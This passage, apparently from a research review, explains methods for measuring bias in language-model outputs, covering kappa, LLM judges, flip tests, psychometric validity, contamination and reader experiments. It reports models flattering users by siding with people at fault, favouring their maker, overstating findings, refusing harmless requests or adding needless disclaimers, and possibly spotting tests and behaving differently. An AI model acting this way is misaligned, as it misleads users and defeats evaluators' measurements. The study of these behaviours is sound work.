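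Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are warranted and that readers often want to know what a result means for them. They use the original text as their standard because the user asked only for a summary. That standard is sensible, but it works better for missing doses than for verbs. Reporting the three features separately would let readers decide which matter to them.

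Generic claims could be common in summaries partly because models rate them as credible. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such claims. The models consistently gave higher ratings than the laypeople did, and the study advises caution in using ChatGPT-5 to summarise science.

### Checking claims and qualifiers

Testers can also plant the details they want to check. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses invented financial texts with at least three or four narrow claims, for example that the use of a digital tool rose 12% among retail clients in one region during one quarter. A summary that gives the 12% without the region or the quarter has widened the claim. Because the testers wrote the qualifiers, they know what to look for and don't have to decide whether a present-tense verb is misleading. However, a text full of narrow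 claims is harder to summarise than most real ones, so the results do not show how often summaries widen claims in practice.

For real texts, a checker can split the output into claims and look for support for each one in the source. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of this kind, which found that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the source they cited. Checking claims catches additions and exaggerations but not omissions. Every claim in the four-sentence summary of the tablet review has support in the review, yet the summary leaves out most of the praise. To catch omissions, the checker also has to list the points in the source and look for each one in the summary.

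Counting words takes much less work. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in the abstracts of machine-learning papers declined by 22.8% after language models came into use, while assertive language remained stable. This is consistent with the idea that models remove caution from what they edit. But the earlier and later abstracts describe different research, so there is no source text for checking whether a particular "may" should have been kept.

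### Labelling passages directly

Some distortions, such as selective quotation or loaded wording, have no simple marker. The usual method is to have people read passages and label the misleading ones. These readers need a written definition with examples, because otherwise one may object to any emotional word while another objects only to false implications.

Two readers will still disagree about some passages, and the raw percentage of agreement makes their agreement look better than it is. Suppose they each read 100 passages. Both label 10 as misleading, the first reader alone labels 8, the second alone labels 7, and neither labels the other 75. They agree on 85 of the 100. Most passages are unobjectionable, though, so they would often agree even if they labelled passages at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

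κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The first reader labels 18% of the passages as misleading and the second 17%. By chance, both would label 0.18 × 0.17 = 3.1% of the passages as misleading, and neither would label 0.82 × 0.83 = 68.1%, so chance agreement is about 71.1%. Observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or about 0.48. Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance agreement 0. A third reader who labelled no passages as misleading would agree with the first on 82% of the passages, but with a kappa of 0.

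The two readers would also report nearly the same rate of misleading passages, 18% and 17%, though they agree on only 10 of the 25 that at least one of them labelled misleading. An auditor who wants only the overall rate might accept this disagreement, but a developer who needs to know which passages to fix could not.

Kappa depends on how common the label is. If both readers had labelled 42 passages and neither had labelled 43, with the same 15 disagreements, they would again agree on 85, but kappa would be 0.70. All four counts are therefore worth publishing alongside kappa. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a third person who did not know where the texts came from recoded 100 of them, and kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. The study's criteria are mostly grammatical, and people can agree more easily on whether a verb is in the present tense than on whether a sentence is misleading.

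Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research organisation, describes a tool that would flag misleading rhetoric as people read. It would identify the claims in a text, retrieve relevant passages from the works cited, run classifiers for different kinds of rhetorical fault, estimate how serious each fault is and choose which ones to show. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, an hour's reading would take about 3 million tokens and cost at least a dollar, possibly hundreds. Forethought considers this too expensive for everything a person reads, but it could be affordable for an audit of a few hundred summaries. The proposal includes no measurements of the flags' accuracy.

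*Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on turning research papers into policy briefs, gives some reason to doubt model judges. It found that leading models often labelled overstated or only partly supported claims as fully supported, and were not sensitive enough to caveats and limits of scope in the source papers. A judge with this fault would miss the overgeneralisations that Peters and Chin-Yee found by hand.

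*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that LLM judges, besides favouring longer texts and their own writing, may favour a text because of its position in the prompt. A tester can measure this effect by showing the judge every pair of texts in both orders. Suppose the judge picks summary A as the less slanted one in 70% of trials when A comes first and in 50% when it comes second. The effect of order is then 20 percentage points, and averaging the two results gives 60%. When a judge labels one text at a time, the order in which the prompt lists the possible labels may also affect its choice.

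A tester can check whether a judge prefers longer summaries by adding a few sentences that repeat a summary's content and seeing whether its rating improves. Length also matters when a judge looks for faults in a single text, because a longer text has more sentences to flag. A 2,000-word interview will usually collect more flags than its 100-word summary, so the fair comparison is flags per sentence.

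Using a judge from a different developer helps reduce self-preference. Alessa and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o-mini, comes from the same company as GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models they tested, although nothing in their results suggests that it judged that model leniently. They justified using a judge partly by citing earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. That figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance, and it measured preferences between answers to questions. A better check would have people label a sample of the same texts in the same way, then compare the kappa between the judge and each person with the kappa between two people.

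### Flip tests

When there is no source text to compare an output with, the tester can change one detail in the prompt and compare the two outputs. Forethought proposes these "flip tests" for sycophancy and for favouring the company that made the model, as part of a wider set of evaluations of how far people can trust AI systems. Forethought gives no results.

A test for sycophancy could use a dispute between two flatmates, Ana and Ben, over who should pay for a broken window. Two versions of the prompt give the same facts, but the user is Ana in one and Ben in the other. The model writes its opinion, and a person or an LLM judge records whom it favours. A sycophantic model favours whichever flatmate is asking, instead of the same one both times.

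One such pair proves little, since a model that took sides at random would favour the user in both versions a quarter of the time and go against the user in both versions equally often. The difference between these two shares is therefore a reasonable bias score. If, out of 100 disputes, a model favours the same party in both versions of 40, the user both times in 45 and the other party both times in 15, the score is 30 percentage points. A model that tended to side against its users would score below zero.

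The same method can show whether sycophancy affects summaries. The tester asks for a neutral summary of the tablet review twice, once as a user who has just bought the tablet and once as a user who has just decided against it. If the first summary keeps six points of praise and two complaints, and the second reverses those numbers, the summaries are slanted toward what each user wants to hear. The request specifies "neutral" because a model could otherwise reasonably give the buyer more advice on adding storage, which someone who has rejected the tablet doesn't need.

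To test whether a model favours its maker, the tester asks it to assess a company's response to a data leak, naming the maker in one version and a competitor in the other. Suppose a judge rates how favourable each assessment is from 1 to 10, and the maker averages 7 and the competitor 6. The extra point might be favouritism, but the two companies may also have different security records, and a model that knows about them has some reason to assess the same response differently. Anchors that carry information raise the same difficulty.

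Giving the test to models from other developers helps to separate favouritism from the effect of reputation. If those models also rate the first company 0.8 points higher, its reputation probably explains most of the gap, and only the remaining 0.2 points suggest favouritism. Invented company names are less useful here than in most tests, because favouritism can't appear if the prompt doesn't identify the model's maker. The tester should also use many incidents and generate several assessments of each, since two texts from the same prompt can easily differ by more than 0.2 points.

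## Checking that a bias score means what it says

A bias score is useful only if another tester would get about the same number and the number reflects the bias it is named after. Psychologists call the first property reliability and the second construct validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) states that the correlation between a test and the behaviour it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate with behaviour at 0.63 at most, even if the bias completely determines the behaviour.

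The table lists five checks, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Check | What the tester does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Runs the same prompts again | The score moves by as much as the gap between two models |
| Reword it | Changes the wording or the order of options, but not the meaning | The model changes its choices |
| Change the context | Puts ordinary conversation before the question | The score changes although the conversation is irrelevant |
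| Use a second test | Measures the same bias with a different kind of question | The two tests rank the models differently |
| Predict behaviour | Compares scores with what the models do in real tasks | Models with high and low scores behave alike |

### Repeating the test

At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, so repeating a test will appear to confirm its result. Lin warns that this setting may also be the least like ordinary use. The answers can still vary, and *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a large open model produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

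Testers learn little about other questions by repeating a question. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. Ten answers to each of five questions are still evidence about only five questions, so a tester with a fixed budget should usually write more questions rather than repeat the same ones.

A more demanding way to repeat the measurement is to retrain the model first. A number called the seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models with three seeds and kept everything else the same. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averages over the seeds were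 more informative, but they correlated only moderately with the scores of the original developers' models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

If a developer changes the instruction data, trains one new model and finds less anchoring, the random seed may be responsible. Itzhak and colleagues could separate the effect of the data from that of the seed because they had several seeds for each combination of pretrained model and data. They measured how well different groupings fitted the models' bias scores, using an index with a maximum of 1. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. They based their conclusion about pretraining on this result, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. But 0.104 is low, so models with the same pretraining still differed a lot.

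### Rewording it

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The questionnaires measure attitudes, but the same checks apply to cognitive biases. GPT-5 rephrased each item, two researchers corrected the rephrased items, and 150 Americans answered both versions to show how consistent people are. Most models were about as consistent across the two versions as the people were. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon also made little difference, with most models repeating at least 75% of their answers.

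Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B to 28% of the racism items. A model that ignored the items and always picked the first option would never give the same answer in both orders, so these two models' scores are very weak evidence of attitudes. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

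A test that fails this check may still rank models correctly. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on cultural values and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed much the same. A stable order is less reassuring for bias scores, because zero separates a bias from its opposite. If rewording lowers every model's score by 0.2, the ranking stays the same, but a model that scored 0.1 now scores −0.1 and appears to have the opposite bias.

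Huang and colleagues deliberately changed the wording by adding instructions such as to think carefully and use only objective facts. This raised their score for response habits, which measures whether a model avoids favouring the first option, by 40.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points on the stereotype questions, barely changed in the information-processing family, and fell by 4.4 points in the judgement family, which includes anchoring. "Accuracy" in the judgement family means giving the same answer as in the control prompt, so the extra text may have made the answers less consistent without strengthening the biases.

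We also cannot tell from these figures which family is the most biased, because they use four different metrics: a shift in percentage points, the share of choices that change with the order of options, accuracy on ambiguous questions, and how often the model picks the first option. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes are not comparable, yet they rank the families from most to least biased.

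The score for response habits has a fault of its own. Its formula is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

where p is how often the model picks the first option. The score is highest when p is 50%. But many of the questions have more than two options, and a model choosing at random would pick the first one 36.8% of the time. That model scores 0.74, while a model that favours the first option and picks it half of the time gets a perfect 1.

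### Looking for the bias inside the model

If a bias is a stable property of a model, it might leave a trace in the model's internal activity that does not depend on the exact prompt. Huang and colleagues looked for such a trace with a classifier. In their first attempt, they compared prompts that contained a bias trigger with prompts that also had an instruction to be objective. The classifier told them apart more than 99% of the time, even in the earliest layers of the network, where the model has done little processing of meaning, because it had learned to detect the extra instruction.

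The second version, which produced the published 97.8% accuracy, gave both prompts the same form of guidance. For example, one suggested that options listed first "may deserve closer consideration", and the other said that order does not reliably indicate quality. This removes the crudest problem, but the classifier may still be detecting the advice. A better test would train it on these prompts, then check whether it can predict which answers shift in ordinary anchoring questions without advice.

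Control experiments considerably weaken the evidence from Huang and colleagues, who reduced biased responses by altering the models' internal activity. Altering it along random directions also reduced the bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction from one family of biases worked about as well on the other families (a reduction of 0.13, compared with 0.14 on its own family). Most of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in almost any way. Classifiers also failed to transfer between Llama and Qwen, with 49.7% accuracy against 50% for guessing. The experiments show that the models represent the two kinds of advice differently, but they don't establish that either model has a stable internal "anchoring" or "framing" property.

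### Changing the context

Most bias tests consist of a single prompt, but people often ask a chatbot for a decision in the middle of a conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested whether the earlier conversation matters, using nine biases from the Malberg test set. Each model answered the usual pair of prompts three times: with nothing before them, after a neutral message from the user, and after a message in which the user showed a bias. A language model wrote the messages, and three others checked that each sounded natural and expressed the intended bias.

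The table shows the average absolute scores of four of the eight models.

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A biased message raised the scores of six of the eight models above their starting points. A neutral message raised the scores of seven, and most models scored higher after the neutral message than after the biased one. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased statement triggers the caution that models learn in training.

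How much a model's bias score changed depended on which bias was being tested, not on which bias the user showed. Scores for the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take, rose after almost any message, while scores for anchoring hardly changed. A user who showed loss aversion, for example, did not make a model more loss-averse than a user with a different bias did.

Like all average absolute scores, these reflect both bias and inconsistency. When Llama-3.1-8B's score rises from 0.350 to 0.436 after an irrelevant message, the model may have become more biased, or its answers may vary more with a longer prompt. The paper also describes its scoring in two ways. The main text uses Malberg and colleagues' formula, but the appendix scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 according to a key.

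Even so, a score from an isolated prompt may not apply to a chatbot in use. The online shop from the earlier example should test its assistant after a few typical messages in which a customer explains, for example, that the old tablet broke and the new one is for a child.

### Using a second test and predicting behaviour

If two tests measure the same bias, models that score high on one should score high on the other. The questionnaires did well on a looser version of this check, which compares related biases. In people, sexism and racism scores tend to rise together, and Jung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between them across models.

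*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a questionnaire about habits that matter for chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Of its 300 items, 240 asked how far the model agreed with a statement, and 60 described a situation and offered four responses. Each model answered every item 30 times, with very stable results. But the two kinds of item, which were meant to measure the same habits, ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067.

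Tests for the same cognitive bias can disagree sharply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B almost ignored the random anchors in Jhang's test but followed the anchors almost completely in Bose's questions about invented commodities. Both tests may be valid, because they measure different things. Jhang's measures whether a model ignores a number that is clearly random, while Bose's measures how it responds to an anchor when it has no other information. A single "anchoring score" for the model would hide this difference.

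The hardest check is whether a score predicts what a model does outside the test. Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores predicted bias in these tasks poorly, and models with lower scores were sometimes more biased. An auditor who relied on the questionnaires would have approved some of the worst models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, got a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt an applicant.

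Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between how the models described themselves and how people rated them was 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. People and LLM judges agreed with each other fairly well (0.51), so the ratings were not simply noise.

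LLM judges can also be misleading. The models' descriptions of how well they adapt to and engage with the user correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings of that behaviour, but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A tester who had used only LLM judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked.

Bias tests may predict a model's behaviour better than its self-descriptions do, because they record its choices. But choosing one of eleven percentages in an invented scenario is very different from most real work, and the large studies by Malberg and colleagues and by Knipper and colleagues did not compare their scores with behaviour in other settings. The shop could make this comparison on a small scale by measuring anchoring in several models with paired prompts, then having each model value second-hand tablets while sellers open with high or low prices. If the models that anchored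 most in the test are not the ones most swayed by the sellers' opening prices, the test won't help the shop choose between them.

### The case against giving models human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm might display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They think a language model's personality score may be equally meaningless.

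First, psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A standard model of a questionnaire is

answer to an item = α + λ × trait + noise,

where α is the item's baseline and λ is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Psychologists estimate both from people's answers. If λ is 0.8 in people but zero in a language model, the model's answer says nothing about the trait, although the scoring sheet will still produce a number. Second, the trait itself may not exist in the model. Extraversion is a summary of how people differ in feeling and behaviour, and models may differ in other ways entirely.

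A human-like score is poor evidence that a questionnaire measures what it claims to measure in a model. Personality questionnaires usually reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the extraversion score. Suppose that half of the items are reversed and a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything. It gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. In one human sample, the average scores for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would look normal for a person. Researchers have found models that agree both that they are introverts and that they are extroverts.

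One reply is to use the names of human traits only for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without implying that the model has any psychological state, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) do in *Large language model psychometrics*. This answers the worry about feelings, but not the problem of calibration. A pattern in questionnaire answers is of little use if it does not appear outside the questionnaire, and Contreras found that this can happen even when the questionnaire asks about models' own habits.

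Paired tests are easier to defend because they compare a model with itself and don't depend on it having a human trait. If a model values a tablet at $180 after seeing one irrelevant number and $120 after seeing another, the number affected the valuation, whether or not anything in the model resembles human anchoring. Sühr and colleagues themselves list this kind of experiment as an advantage of studying machines, since researchers can change the order of the options and observe the effect on the same model. They can't ask a person the same question twice without the person remembering the first time.

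The defence covers only the effect that the tester observed. A tester who averages many pairs into an "anchoring score" and uses it to predict other behaviour is assuming that the pairs have something in common, and has to show that they do. Comparing two models' scores also needs justification, because a model that knows the population of Florida has less reason to use an anchor than one that doesn't, so a difference in scores may be a difference in knowledge. To claim that a model anchors more or less than people do, the tester needs results from people who took the same test under similar conditions.

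### A reversed framing effect

Kraishan's study, from October 2026, contradicts earlier results from the same test set, and the reasons are worth working through. It took five items for each of six biases from the Malberg set and gave them to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. With ten answers to each prompt at every setting, this took 12,350 calls. The score for an item is

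k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) / range of the scale,

where k is the sign factor from Malberg and colleagues' formula, so a positive score should again mean a bias in the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
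| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing effect | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

Only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically significant after a correction for testing six biases. The loss-aversion score was the largest, but results varied widely across its five items.

The study mainly aimed to find out whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Psychologists often attribute human biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower thought can correct. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, or with the same models with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models' bias scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 higher on average (interval −0.010 to 0.074), so there was no sign that reasoning helped.

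Raising the limit on reasoning tokens did not reduce anchoring either, though the limits often failed to control how much the models reasoned. Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79% of calls. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to the limits and reasoned longer as they rose, and it averaged no more than 620 tokens. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five items, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and not quite statistically significant.

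The reversed framing effect is the surprising part. The older models in Malberg and colleagues' study had an average framing score of 0.41. There are several possible explanations:

- The models have changed. Most of Kraishan's models are newer, and later training may have altered how they respond to wording.
- The models have overcorrected. Kraishan suggests that training on people's preferences may have pushed them past neutral. This is plausible for loss aversion, because a model that simply picks the option with the higher expected value would look less loss-averse than people. It is less plausible for framing. A model that had learned to be rational should ignore the wording, which would give a score of zero.
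- The five items are unusual. Kraishan replies that chance in choosing items would not give all seven models the same sign. But all seven models answered the same five items, so an oddity in those items could affect every model.
- The scoring differs. Malberg and colleagues used single answers at temperature zero, while Kraishan averaged ten answers at a temperature of 1. This could change the size of a score but is unlikely to reverse it.

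A simpler possibility is that the sign is wrong. Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Weerasekara and colleagues print it in the same order. Kraishan's formula subtracts the control from the treatment, yet Kraishan describes applying the test set's own values of k "as specified". Suppose k is 1 and a model rates a plan 6 out of 7 in the control, which mentions 80% success, and 4 in the treatment, which mentions 20% failure. Malberg and colleagues' simplified formula gives (6 − 4) / 6 = 0.33, an ordinary framing effect, while Kraishan's gives (4 − 6) / 6 = −0.33, a reversed one.

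This sign error would leave anchoring scores positive, because the original anchoring formula measures the distance from the anchor, and an answer that rises towards a high anchor gets a positive score either way. The error would reverse the scores for biases that use the simplified formula. The table shows a very similar pattern. The framing scores in the two studies are also similar in size.

This is only a conjecture, because the code may handle the sign correctly even if the printed formula does not. Kraishan has released the code and data, so it is easy to check. Another check is to run an older model with a known positive framing score through the same procedure. If its score is negative, the items or the scoring are responsible, and if it stays positive, the newer models probably have changed. Until someone does this, it is too early to say that newer models have a reversed framing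 effect.

A sign error would not change the finding that reasoning does not reduce the size of the biases, because size does not depend on direction. It would change how to interpret the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which became slightly more negative with more reasoning. Kraishan describes this as moving further from the human direction, but if the signs were reversed, reasoning would have made these models slightly more human-like.

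### Tests that the model has seen or recognises

Binz and Schulz's worry that GPT-3 had memorised the classic vignettes, a problem called data contamination, applies to any published test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) gives an example from tests of whether models can track what other people believe. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on one set of stories in which an object is in a box. When the object was on the box instead, its accuracy fell to 0%. An object on top of a box is in plain view, which should change the answer, but GPT-4 apparently kept answering the familiar version.

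Contamination can affect anchoring and framing items even though most have no correct answer to memorise. A model that has read many discussions of anchoring may have learned to give the same answer with and without the anchor. Malberg and colleagues' items have been public since 2024, so they could be in the training data of newer models, which is another reason scores might differ between generations. A tester can check for contamination by writing new items of the same kind. If a model scores 0.1 on the published items and 0.4 on the new ones, contamination probably lowered its score on the published items.

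Even when items are new, a model may detect that they are a test and answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. A prompt that asks whether a percentage is higher or lower than 65, and then asks for an estimate, looks like a psychology experiment whatever the topic. Similarly, Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women in their questionnaires may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. Test detection could also explain the lower scores after openly biased messages in the study by Weerasekara and colleagues, but neither study tested this directly.

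Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it recognised the test, for example if it writes that this is an anchoring question, but can't rule that out. Work that Kraishan cites found that reasoning models usually don't mention hints that influenced their answers.

A more reliable check hides the test in an ordinary task. The shop could give its assistant a long customer email that asks what a used tablet is worth and includes an order number, 65 in one version and 650 in the other. The order number has no bearing on the tablet's price, so the two valuations should match. If they differ much more than in the textbook version of the test, the textbook score understates the bias.

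## Measuring the effect on readers

Experimenters usually measure the effect on readers by randomly assigning people to read either the generated text or a control text, then comparing their choices or beliefs. Comparing people who already use AI summaries with people who don't would be much less informative, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people who read summaries may be in more of a hurry and more willing to buy.

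### Designing the experiment

The effect is the average outcome among people who read the generated text minus the average outcome among people who read the control text. What it measures depends mostly on the control. Suppose that 40% of shoppers would buy the Samsung tablet after reading the original review, 30% after reading a faithful summary, and 25% after reading the model's summary of the same length. Compared with the original, the model's summary lowers purchases by 15 percentage points, but 10 of these come from shortening the review and only 5 from the model's distortion of it. An experimenter who used only the original as a control could not separate the two.

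The choice of outcome measure also matters. Asking people whether they would buy a product is easy, but they can say yes without spending anything. Having them choose between the product and a sum of money gives better evidence. For news or history, the outcome is usually a belief, and checking the facts in a text is a poor substitute for measuring what readers believe. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written history summaries slightly shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though the questions to the chatbot were neutral and the facts were accurate.

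Experimenters also have to decide how much is at stake for the participants and how long to wait before measuring the effect. Most measure it within minutes, so they cannot tell whether it lasts until the reader next goes shopping.

Small effects require very large samples. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share who say yes and d is the difference the experimenter hopes to detect. If p is about 50%, a difference of 32 points needs only 39 people per group. A difference of 5 points needs 1,600, and half a point needs 160,000. Researchers with a modest budget therefore have a good reason to pick texts with large distortions, but their results then apply only to texts like those.

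### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues tested how summaries affect people's willingness to buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They chose neutral or negative reviews whose summaries were positive. The 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review, and they were willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

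The paper's abstract and UC San Diego's announcement both say that people were "32% more likely" to buy, which understates the relative effect in this experiment. The gap between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points, but 84 / 52 is about 1.62, so people were about 62% more likely to buy. The unrounded figures in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 83.7% and 52.3%, give 60%.

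The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which for these percentages implies about 690 answers, or roughly ten from each participant. The test treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same person may be related, since someone who likes gadgets may say yes to nearly everything. The 32-point gap is probably still too large to be due to chance. The result on prices comes from a model designed for repeated answers from the same person.

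Accounts differ on what the participants were deciding. According to UC San Diego, they said whether they would buy a product. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, they chose between two products of the same kind from different manufacturers, such as two electric kettles. If ScienceBlog is right, the 52% is about what we would expect for two equally attractive kettles, and the effect is on which one people choose. A slanted summary could then move many sales from one manufacturer to another without increasing total sales.

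The control text is also a problem. Participants read either a full review or a short summary with a different tone, so the 32-point difference may partly reflect length. A third group reading faithful summaries would have shown how much of the difference was due to the change in tone.

### From selected summaries to all summaries

The average effect of summaries depends on how often such extreme changes happen. The first version of the paper reports that four models turned a negative review into a positive summary in 1.4% to 2.2% of their product summaries. If only these summaries affected purchases, and each had the full effect of 32 points, the average effect over all summaries would be about 0.4 to 0.7 points (0.014 × 32 to 0.022 × 32).

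This estimate leaves out the changes from neutral to positive. Some of the reviews in the experiment were neutral, and including those changes raises the estimate to about 1.2 or 1.3 points. More importantly, it leaves out the many summaries that were less favourable than the reviews they summarised. The table shows the total changes in each direction, based on Alessa and colleagues' breakdown.

| Model | Negative to positive | Neutral to positive | All changes upwards | All changes downwards |
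|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.4% | 2.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.2% | 1.6% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

If every upward change raised purchases by 32 points and every downward change lowered them by 32, the average effect would be within half a point of zero for the first three models and a fall of about 4 points for Phi-3-mini. These assumptions are crude, since a change from positive to neutral probably matters less than a complete reversal, but they show that the experiment is not evidence that AI summaries make people buy more overall. UC San Diego's explanation, that models introduce a positive framing, fits the selected examples but not the four models' product summaries as a whole.

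The estimate also does not count distortions that leave the sentiment label unchanged, such as when a positive summary omits a serious fault. It has the sentiment measure's other weaknesses too, and the figure for a current shopping assistant could be quite different.

Individual shoppers and sellers can be harmed even when the average effect is near zero. If one shopper buys a bad headlamp because of a glowing summary and another passes over a good one because of a harsh summary, the two effects can cancel out in the average even though both shoppers chose badly.

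### Flattering advice

The best evidence about readers' judgements comes from experiments on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. In one example, reprinted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply said that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention commendable and blamed the park.

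Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments, whose plans they registered before collecting the data. In one, 804 people read a dispute like those on Reddit, imagined being the person at fault, and then read an AI reply that either sided with that person or agreed with the human verdict. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants in both experiments then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed the average answer, compared with the other replies.

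| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |

These experiments avoid the main weakness of the purchase experiment because Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The people in the second experiment also had a real stake in the conflict.

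The control was an AI that did not take the user's side, and neither experiment had a group without advice. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattering replies making people more stubborn and how much from critical replies making them more conciliatory. This doesn't matter to someone choosing between the two chatbots, but the results don't show that talking to a sycophantic chatbot makes people 10% less willing to apologise than talking to nobody.

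It is also harder to say what people should have concluded about their own conflicts. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had already blamed the person asking. Some participants in the second experiment may have been in the right, and a chatbot that told them so would have been accurate. The second experiment shows that sycophancy changes people's judgements, but the imagined disputes are better evidence that it makes those judgements worse.

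Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Users' ratings would therefore be a bad way to detect this effect, and training a model on such ratings might increase it.

Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* in March 2026, with three preregistered experiments and 2,405 participants. They confirmed that even one interaction with a sycophantic AI makes people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The experiments measured only intentions, and the researchers did not check who later apologised.

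### Learning from a biased AI

In the experiments so far, people responded to a particular text. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people also learn an AI's bias and apply it to new cases. Their experiments involved 1,401 people.

In the main experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The experiment had three steps:

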